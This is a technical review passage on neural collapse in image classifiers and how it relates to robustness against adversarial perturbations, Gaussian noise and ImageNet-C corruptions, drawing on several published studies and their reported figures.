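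They took both the search method and the measure from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015). For a linear classifier, the shortest route to another class is perpendicular to the border between the two classes, and a simple formula gives its length. DeepFool treats a deep network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest border of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The search is greedy and can miss a shorter route, so the distance it finds is an upper limit on the true distance.

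Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it to six networks:

| Dataset | Network | Perturbation length / image length |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.20 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 0.0027 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 0.0019 |

On ImageNet, a perturbation with a norm a few thousandths of the image's was enough to change the label. A weaker search would have made the networks look more robust. For the Network in Network model, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, gave a relative perturbation size of 0.12, about five times higher than the stronger search gave.

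A gain of 0.0252 could therefore double a CIFAR-10 network's distance to the boundary and still leave it too small to withstand an attack that can change every pixel value by 8/255. Papyan and colleagues normalised their images, so on CIFAR-10 this gain is a distance of about 0.35 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Such an attack can cross a nearly flat boundary from about 1.4 away, or 0.10 on their measure. A network that started at 0.030 and gained 0.025 would have little more than half that distance. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks and may have scaled the pixels differently.

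The mean gain is nearly ten times the median, so it comes mostly from a minority of the networks. At least eleven of the 21 gains were no larger than the median, so the other ten averaged at least 0.49, about half the length of the image. That is far above anything in the table, and part of it may be an artefact of the search. If an implementation linearises the softmax probabilities rather than the class scores, its first step is much too long near a confidently classified image, because the probabilities hardly change there. With two classes and scores that are linear in the pixels, the step is sinh(m)/m times the true distance, where m is the margin. This factor is about 7 at a margin of 4 and 186 at a margin of 8. Margins grow throughout the terminal phase, so with such an implementation the measure would rise even if the decision boundary didn't move.

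Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite trend with the same search method. They tracked the average distance for 1,000 random training and test images during standard training. The distance jumped after the first epoch and then shrank, at first quickly and then more slowly, with no significant difference between training and test images. When they replaced half of each batch with attacked images, the distance stayed much larger. Their plots cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but they state that CIFAR-10 behaves the same way.

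The two studies cover partly different phases. The Fashion-MNIST plots stop after 40 epochs, when the network still made errors, while Papyan and colleagues measured from the point of zero training error. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since the MNIST network reached almost zero error quickly and the distance between its images and the decision boundary kept shrinking a little. Whether the terminal phase usually moves the boundary away from the images is therefore unsettled. Humayun and colleagues saw networks become robust late in training, but mainly without batch normalisation, which Papyan and colleagues used.

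### Attacks on collapsed networks

Su and colleagues attacked their standardly trained networks with projected gradient descent. Each step changes every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. They ran ten steps per image and computed new perturbations against each epoch's network.

The attacks cut accuracy on the training images to zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, the scatter within classes didn't shrink during training, and the class means didn't form a simplex. Gaussian noise with the same variance had barely changed either measure from its values on clean images, so the attacks' effect comes from the direction of the perturbation.

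Measures based on the true labels don't distinguish disordered features from features that moved neatly to other classes. Suppose an attack on a collapsed ten-class network sends every image exactly to the class mean of a wrong class, and spreads each class evenly over the other nine. Each class's centred mean is then −1/9 of its clean value, because the ten clean centred means add up to zero. The trace ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) would be 80, although every feature vector is at a vertex of the original simplex.

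Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the attacked images by predicted label. The usual measures work poorly on these groups because their sizes are very uneven, and with CIFAR-100 some classes may receive no images. The researchers instead compared each group's mean with the clean mean of its predicted class, after subtracting the clean global mean from both. The angles between the two were generally small compared with the 96 degrees between two clean class means in the ten-class simplex. The lengths of the group means varied from class to class.

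They call this movement "cluster leaping". The features could instead have ended up somewhere between the classes, because the attack only raises the loss on the true class and doesn't specify where the features should go.

Small angles between averages don't quite rule that out, though. Suppose all the images now labelled "dog" had stopped halfway between their own class mean and the dog mean. If they came evenly from the other nine classes, their components perpendicular to the dog mean would cancel, and their average would point exactly towards the dog mean, at 0.44 of its length. If they all came from one class, the angle between their average and the dog mean would be 48 degrees. The uneven lengths that Su and colleagues found could partly reflect differences in how far the images had moved.

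### Choosing the destination

A second experiment removes this ambiguity with a targeted attack, in which the perturbation lowers the loss for a wrong class chosen in advance. Su and colleagues assigned the targets in a circle, so that images of class 1 were perturbed toward class 2, images of class 2 toward class 3, and images of the last class toward the first. Each target class then receives the same number of images, all from a single source class, so nothing can cancel. The attack succeeded on every image.

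For these groups, the angles between the class means approached those of a simplex. The means also lined up with the classifier's weight vectors, so NC3 went towards zero. The attacked features must have moved most of the way to the target class's direction, because stopping halfway would have left each mean 48 degrees from its target and brought neighbouring classes in the circle closer together.

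But the perturbed features did not reproduce the original arrangement. The class means still had unequal lengths, and NC1 didn't converge, so the features within each group remained spread out. Su and colleagues write that the perturbed points end up "almost exactly in the target class-mean vertex", which describes the points' directions better than their positions. More carefully, they describe a less concentrated structure around the original simplex, with uneven lengths.

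Su and colleagues also tried weaker attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 networks, with limits of 2/255 and 4/255 per pixel value. They scaled the step size with the limit so that the weaker attacks worked properly. The collapse measures worsened steadily as the attacks grew stronger, with no sign of a sharp threshold below which the simplex is unaffected. Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette were broadly similar to those on CIFAR-10.

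A worst-case perturbation is much more effective than random noise of the same size because the features respond strongly to only a few of the thousands of pixel directions, and the perturbation can lie entirely along those few.

### The early layers

The damage appears late in the network. Su and colleagues measured collapse at the output of five successive stages in the ResNet and eight in the VGG. For clean images, the scatter within classes fell steadily with depth. Attacked images were as tightly clustered as clean ones in the early layers, but this clustering broke down in the later layers. By contrast, Arora and colleagues found that random noise shrinks in relative size as it passes through a network.

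They also classified the attacked images by the nearest clean class mean in each layer. In the early layers, this rule was right for about 40% of the attacked images, on both training and test data. Random guessing would be right for 10%, and the full network was right for almost none. The rule did worse in the early layers of networks trained on attacked images, but Su and colleagues caution that the two accuracies are not directly comparable.

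The 40% is probably because the attack did not target the early layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this on a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. They trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer and attacked the network's final prediction, again with a limit of 8/255. The classifiers' accuracy fell only slightly in most layers and collapsed in the last few. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in those last layers, so a picture of a dog altered to be classified as a car still had mostly dog-like features in the middle of the network.

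They then attacked the classifiers of individual layers. Accuracy dropped to zero at whichever layer they attacked, but the effect mostly stayed near that layer. Attacks on early layers had little effect on middle and late ones, and attacks on middle layers had little effect on early and late ones. An early layer is therefore about as easy to fool as the last one when attacked directly.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, got a similar result with a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When a separate test flagged an image as attacked, they replaced the network's prediction with a vote among three middle layers, each choosing the class whose average features were most similar to the image's. This raised accuracy on attacked test images from 4.9% to 46.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 80.0%. Sun and colleagues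 conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness. But their attack targeted the final output, not the vote, so the experiment shows only that the attack doesn't transfer well to earlier layers. When Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tailored their attacks to a defence built on intermediate layers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11%.

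### Robust training with and without collapse

A network trained to withstand these attacks can show a simplex on attacked images too. Su and colleagues continued adversarial training until the networks made no mistakes on clean or attacked training images. Both sets of features collapsed, although the attacked ones stayed more scattered. The angle between the two simplexes grew at first, then shrank almost to zero. Su and colleagues attributed the early growth to attacks becoming more effective once separate clusters started to form. By the end of training, classifying images by the nearest class mean was also robust.

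This holds for the training images, but on attacked test images the accuracy of the robust networks stayed below 40% and their features did not form a simplex. The features of clean test images collapsed even less than they do after standard training.

TRADES produces robust networks with little collapse. Su and colleagues weighted its penalty for predictions that change under attack six times as heavily as the cross-entropy on clean images, and both terms fell close to zero during training. But the scatter was about ten times larger than after adversarial training, on both clean and attacked images, and the class means did not approach a simplex even long after the terminal phase began.

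Neural collapse is therefore not necessary for robustness, and the standard networks show that it isn't sufficient either. *CÆNL* concludes that researchers should test robustness separately instead of inferring it from compact clean features. It adds that attack results mean little unless researchers report the type and value of the size limit and how they preprocessed the images.

Full collapse might even make it harder to tell which images are vulnerable. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied 32 robustly trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each test image, they estimated the distance to the decision boundary in pixel space and compared it with the gap between the two highest class scores. In 30 of the networks, the two quantities ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.68 and 0.85, where 1 means the same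 order. In those networks, the score gap could replace a slow search for the boundary, because computing it takes a single pass through the network.

If every cat image had exactly the same features, every cat image would also have the same score gap, however close it was to the boundary in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks do not fully reach this state. They suggest that the small remaining deviations from the class mean contain the information about vulnerability, but they leave the effect of a long terminal phase of training to future work.

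## Where stronger noise breaks the arrangement

Gaussian noise at 8/255 hardly changed the collapse measures that Su and colleagues computed, and apparently no one has repeated their test with stronger noise. But many researchers have tested pretrained classifiers on much noisier images and found that accuracy falls a long way. Two recent studies of this kind also tracked where the features of the noisy images go.

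### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets for corruption robustness, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, several blurs, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 version. Networks should not be trained on the corrupted images, since the aim is to measure how well they handle corruptions they haven't seen.

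The software package yamle contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, which gives the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise at each severity. The 8/255 used by Su and colleagues is 0.031 on the same scale.

| Severity | CIFAR-sized images | Multiple of 8/255 | ImageNet-sized images | Multiple of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 3.8 |
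| 3 | 0.08 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.38 | 12.1 |

Even the mildest severity is stronger than the noise that Su and colleagues used.

Strong noise also stops averaging to zero, because the code clips every noisy pixel to the range from 0 to 1. At severity 5 on ImageNet, clipping raises the average value of a black pixel by about 0.15 and lowers that of a white pixel by the same amount, so the noise reduces the picture's contrast as well as making it grainy. At 8/255, each shift is about 0.013.

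Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, report that a pretrained ResNet-50 labelled only 33.7% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly under Gaussian noise at severity 5, the highest level. A vision transformer reached 34.9% on ImageNet-C. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the transformer's accuracy fell from 70.8% at severity 1 to 38.8% at severity 5, losing between 5 and 12 points at each step. Better networks lose some of their advantage under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean ImageNet images, but 80% as many under Gaussian noise.

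Accuracy falls to 34% at severity 5 on CIFAR, which doesn't fit a simple extrapolation from the small-noise result. The square rule would give an NC1 of about 0.10, and practically every image would keep its label. For equal scatter in all nine directions of the simplex to cause the drop by itself, its standard deviation in each direction would have to be slightly larger than the length of a centred class mean, and NC1 would be about 9.

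This gap of nearly a hundredfold is only a rough estimate, because it compares a ResNet-50 on test images with Su and colleagues' different networks on training images. My best reading is still that at three times their noise level, either the features no longer respond in proportion to the noise or much of the damage is of a kind that NC1 doesn't measure, such as a common shift.

### Splitting the displacement into shifts

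In *NEO*, Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025) used a ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 768 features, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. For each of 50,000 images, they compared the features of a clean copy with those of a copy with Gaussian noise at severity 5, and found a large shift common to the images. Su and colleagues did not compare clean and noisy copies of the same image.

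The comparison splits the displacement into three parts. If x̃ is the noisy copy of an image x of class c, then

h(x̃) = h(x) + Δ_G + Δ_c + δ

The global shift Δ_G is the noisy global mean minus the clean one. The class shift Δ_c is the noisy class mean minus the clean one, minus Δ_G. The remainder δ is specific to each image and averages to zero within each class.

Δ_G does not affect NC1, NC2 or NC3 when the means are recomputed. The class shifts move the class means relative to each other, so they can distort the simplex and reduce its alignment with the weight vectors. The remainders add scatter within the classes, which NC1 measures.

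Murphy and colleagues subtracted the parts one at a time and compared the result with the clean features. The angles in the table are the arccosines of the average cosines.

| Subtracted from the noisy features | Average cosine with the clean features | Angle | Average difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.44 | 116° | 4.33 |
| Global shift | 0.51 | 59° | 3.65 |
| Global and class shifts | 0.64 | 50° | 5.47 |
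| Noisy global mean | 0.49 | 61° | 3.64 |

Before any correction, a typical noisy feature vector points more than 90 degrees away from its clean original. A displacement must be at least as long as the vector itself to turn it that far, which is well beyond the small displacements that would fit the 8/255 result.

Removing the global shift raises the cosine by far the most, and removing the class shift as well raises it slightly further. The individual part is still large, since an image with a cosine of 0.64 after both corrections must have a δ at least 77% as long as its clean feature vector.

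Murphy and colleagues point out a surprising result in the last column. Removing the class shift brings the features' directions closer to the clean ones but makes their lengths less like the clean ones. A simple model reproduces this. Suppose each clean feature vector sits at its class mean and has length 1, and noise shrinks the class means towards the global mean by a factor a and adds a perpendicular component δ. The cosines of 0.51 and 0.64 then require a ≈ 0.71 and a δ of length 1.2. With the global shift removed, the noisy features have length about 1.40, which is already too long. Removing the class shift as well restores the lost part of the class mean and increases their length to 1.56. The excess over the clean length therefore grows by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.5 in the measurements.

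If this model is roughly right, severe noise pulls the class means almost a third closer together and scatters each class by more than its mean's original distance from the centre. The scatter must also be uneven across directions, because the network mislabels 43% of the images. If a δ of length 1.2 were spread evenly over all 768 features, its standard deviation would be only 0.04 in each, while the border between two classes would be about 0.5 from either mean. The network would then make almost no errors.

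The first row of the table is harder to explain. If the clean features averaged to zero, their inner products with any common shift would cancel over the dataset. Adding the shift could then bring the average cosine close to zero, but shouldn't make it strongly negative unless the features varied a lot in length. The clean features of this network therefore probably share a component that points against the shift. But subtracting the noisy global mean works almost as well as subtracting the true shift, which suggests that the clean mean is small, and the averages alone aren't enough to settle the question.

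### Re-centring the noisy features

Murphy and colleagues built on this finding with NEO, a test-time adaptation method, which adjusts a trained network to new conditions during use, without labels. NEO keeps a running average of the features of incoming images and subtracts it from each feature vector before passing it to the linear classifier, without changing any weights.

Subtracting Δ_G would be ideal, but it requires the clean mean. Under neural collapse, the noisy global mean can be used instead. In the free-feature model with cross-entropy and balanced classes, the optimal class features sum to zero, so the clean global mean is zero and the noisy global mean equals the shift. The model doesn't predict that the shift will be the same for every class, but experiments support this. Averaging over images from a single class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points.

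Across all 15 corruptions at severity 5, re-centring raised the ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%. The abstract gives these figures for a single batch of 64 images, but the detailed results give them for 512. The difference probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found that using more than 64 images improved accuracy only marginally.

The average hides how little re-centring does for noise. Low contrast, where accuracy jumped from 32.6% to 58.2%, supplies nearly half of the whole gain. Gaussian noise gives much smaller gains, both on the ViT-Base and on the other networks in the study:

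| Network | Gaussian noise, unchanged | Gaussian noise, re-centred | All 15 corruptions, unchanged | All 15 corruptions, re-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 33.4% | 36.0% | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| ViT-Base | 57.0% | 57.7% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| ViT-Large | 63.1% | 64.5% | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.0% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 25.7% |

The global shift accounts for most of the change in direction under Gaussian noise, but removing it from the ViT-Base recovers only 0.7 points of accuracy. The shift must therefore raise or lower the scores of competing classes by similar amounts. Most of the errors come from the class shifts and individual displacements, which re-centring does not remove.

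A shift in the earlier layers can matter much more than one at the last layer. In networks with batch normalisation, noise makes the stored averages wrong. Chen and colleagues recomputed these averages on the noisy test batches, which raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 33.7% to 62.4% under Gaussian noise at severity 5. The correction used no labels, so a large part of the damage in that network was a change in its units' typical output shared by all the images.

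Updating the batch normalisation as well as re-centring the features doesn't help every network under noise. On ImageNet-C, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.0% to 13.9%, although it helped on most of the blur, weather and digital corruptions. The drop may have occurred because a small batch gives a poor estimate of the averages when there are a thousand classes, but Murphy and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

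### Distances to the weight vectors

Chen and colleagues approach the same problem from the classifier's side. A shift towards a wrong class matters more than a shift of the same length in a harmless direction, so they measure how close each feature vector comes to the weight vectors:

d(x, c) = ‖ h(x)/‖h(x)‖ − w_c/‖w_c‖ ‖

Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so d depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. In a simplex with a thousand classes, the weight vectors of any two classes are also 1.41 apart.

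During standard training on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the distance between each image's features and the weight vector of its true class fell towards zero. Chen and colleagues present this as a new property for individual images, which they call NC3+, but it nearly follows from the familiar neural collapse properties. If every class shrinks to a point and the class means line up with the weight vectors, then each image's features also line up with the weight vector of its class, provided the global mean is zero. The formula doesn't centre the features, so a large global mean would keep the distance above zero even in a perfectly collapsed network.

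For each ImageNet-C image, Chen and colleagues measure the distance from its features to the weight vector of its true class and to that of the class the network predicts. The two distances are equal when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the distance to the true class is much larger, and the gap widens as Gaussian noise gets more severe. Chen and colleagues show this in plots without giving numerical values. They conclude that the features drift away from the correct weight vector towards a wrong one, and that this drift is the main cause of the lost accuracy.

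Part of that is true by definition, because if the weight vectors have equal lengths and the biases are equal, the class with the highest score is the class with the smallest d. A misclassified image is then always closer to the predicted class than to the true one, whatever happened to its features. The widening gap is a real finding, but the plots compare different images at each severity rather than following any one image. Mild noise mostly causes errors on images that were already close to a border, and severe noise adds images that started much further away.

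Misclassified images are further from the predicted class's weight vector than correctly classified images are from theirs. The noisy features cross a border but don't end up as close to the new class. Su and colleagues found that targeted worst-case perturbations instead carried the class averages almost exactly into the direction of the target class. Random noise has no target, and in the simple model above it also shrinks the class means, which would leave the features between classes instead of at another corner.

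Some class information remains under stronger noise. The adaptation method of Chen and colleagues updates the network on the unlabelled test images and pulls each feature vector towards the weight vectors of its most plausible classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C under severe Gaussian noise was 70.9% with this method, compared with 62.4% when only the batch-normalisation averages were updated. Because the method changes the weights, this result isn't evidence that the arrangement survived in the original network.

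### Severe noise and the small-noise test

These experiments differ from those at 8/255 in too many ways for us to conclude from the combined results that the simplex holds up to some threshold and then breaks.

| Study | Images | Gaussian noise | Network | Collapse on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Training images | 0.031 | VGG-11, ResNet-18 | Clear |
| Murphy and colleagues | Validation images | 0.38 | ViT-Base | Weak |
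| Chen and colleagues | Test and validation images | 0.10 on CIFAR, 0.08 to 0.38 on ImageNet | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | Shown for other networks, on ImageNet-100 |

The first difference alone could explain a lot. The features of clean test images don't collapse, so a test image is already some distance from its class mean, and often near a class boundary, before noise is added.

The ViT-Base isn't a good stand-in for a collapsed network either. Murphy and colleagues measured its collapse on ImageNet with formulas from earlier work on language models, and got 0.51 for NC1, 1.01 for NC2 and 0.95 for NC3, where full collapse would give 0. These values aren't directly comparable with those of Papyan and colleagues, who used different formulas, but none of them is small. For NC4 they report 0.92, apparently the share of images on which the classifier agrees with the nearest class mean. NC1, which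 measures scatter within classes, was 0.46 in the ViT-Large and 0.61 in the ViT-Small.

A perfect simplex is impossible in that network anyway, because a thousand classes need 999 dimensions and the ViT-Base has only 768 features. The ViT-Small has 384, so of the three transformers, only the ViT-Large, with 1,024, has enough. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't require collapse, and they use ordinary public models.

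The training recipe also seems to matter as much as the noise. The transformer of Chen and colleagues and the ViT-Base of Murphy and colleagues have the same design, and both were tested on ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5. One reached 34.9% accuracy and the other 57.0%. The two evaluations may also have prepared the images differently, but a 22-point gap between two sets of weights for the same design makes it risky to infer any threshold from a single pretrained model.

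The severe-noise studies show only that random noise can displace the features by more than their own length, and that a large part of that displacement can be common to all classes. This is mainly a reason to check the uncentred class means in the small-noise test, since they can drift through the second-order effect of noise on the average feature. It isn't evidence that they drifted much at 8/255.

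*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "instability" to mean changes in a network's predictions between copies saved at different epochs. The network is more likely to get an input wrong if its predicted probabilities vary a lot across 30 copies, so testers can label that input first. The paper's perturbed images all come from worst-case attacks, not random noise, so it does not close the gap. Three of the attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the fourth searches for a small perturbation.

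ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, is probably the closest existing data on test images with small random noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich added very slight noise to clean validation images and counted how often the predicted label changed. Comparing each noisy image with its clean original is the right approach, but a label can stay the same while the features move a long way, so the count gives no information about the simplex.

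### Noise during training

The networks discussed so far were trained on clean images and exposed to noise afterwards. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) instead trained small fully connected networks on corrupted images with correct labels and tested them on clean images. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), and replaced each training pixel with a random value with probability p. At p = 0.8, when a person can hardly recognise anything in the training images, the networks still labelled about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly on all three datasets.

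Their explanation is that a network in this situation ends up comparing each image with the average image of every class. For clean inputs with d pixels, the score of class i is approximately

constant + B(1 − p)(N/C) · (1/d) Σ_k x_k (x̄_k^i − x̄_k) + random error

Here x_k is pixel k of the test image, x̄^i is the average of the clean training images of class i, x̄ is the average of all the clean training images, and B depends on the network's design. N is the number of training images and C is the number of classes. The network never receives the clean images, but their averages emerge because independent noise largely cancels in a sum of many images.

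The derivation uses the theory of very wide networks. In that theory, a network trained with squared error in effect classifies a test image by a weighted vote of the training images, where each image's weight depends on its similarity to the test image.

1. If the training images were pure noise, they would be interchangeable. On average, each would be equally similar to every other, so the vote would treat all of them alike.
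2. A faint remnant of the real images changes this slightly. To first order, the similarity between a test image and a training image changes in proportion to the inner product of the two clean images.
3. Adding up these changes over the images of one class gives the inner product with that class's average image. Comparing classes removes the part that they share, which leaves the centred average.

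The network's depth and activation function change the constants but not the rule. In principle, B could be negative for some data and noise, which would reverse the ranking, but Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that B is not negative when images and noise have matching mean and variance.

After two constants were fitted, the formula matched almost exactly the average scores of networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on 4,000 images at p = 0.97. The networks began to depart from the formula below p ≈ 0.9. The formula also implies that the squared ratio of signal to random error grows as (1 − p)² d N/C, so doubling the number of images N or the number of pixels d should double it. On a logarithmic plot of this squared ratio against N times d, the measured slope was 1.03, compared with a predicted 1.

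This resembles NC4, where the classifier also decides by class means, but the means are taken in different spaces. In a collapsed network, they are averages of features computed by many nonlinear layers, so an image can look nothing like its class's average photograph and still have features close to its class mean. Under heavy training noise, they are averages of pixels, and the whole network acts like a single linear layer. That works for centred digits, whose average images are recognisable. It would work badly for photographs of cats in different poses, and Tahmassebpur and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

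The noise in these experiments is also much stronger than in the benchmarks. In the Gaussian version, each training image is (1 − p)x + pξ, where the image x and the noise ξ have the same variance. The centroid rule takes over at about p = 0.9, when the noise is nine times as strong as the image. Severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C, where the noise is about 0.4 times the spread of the pixel values, corresponds to p ≈ 0.3.

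In a second experiment, which bears more directly on standard training, Tahmassebpur and colleagues added noise to the MNIST training and test images at separate levels and trained 20 networks at each training level. Accuracy at a given test noise level was highest when the training level was about the same, and clean training images were best only for clean test images. If the test level was unknown, training at a noise level of p ≈ 0.65 gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels.

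Standard training is at one end of that range, so some of the loss on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C comes from training without noise and isn't a fixed limit of the networks. It is unknown whether training with noise also lets the simplex survive stronger noise. Most of these networks were trained for 20 or 30 epochs, and Tahmassebpur and colleagues didn't compute any collapse measures on the networks' last hidden layer.
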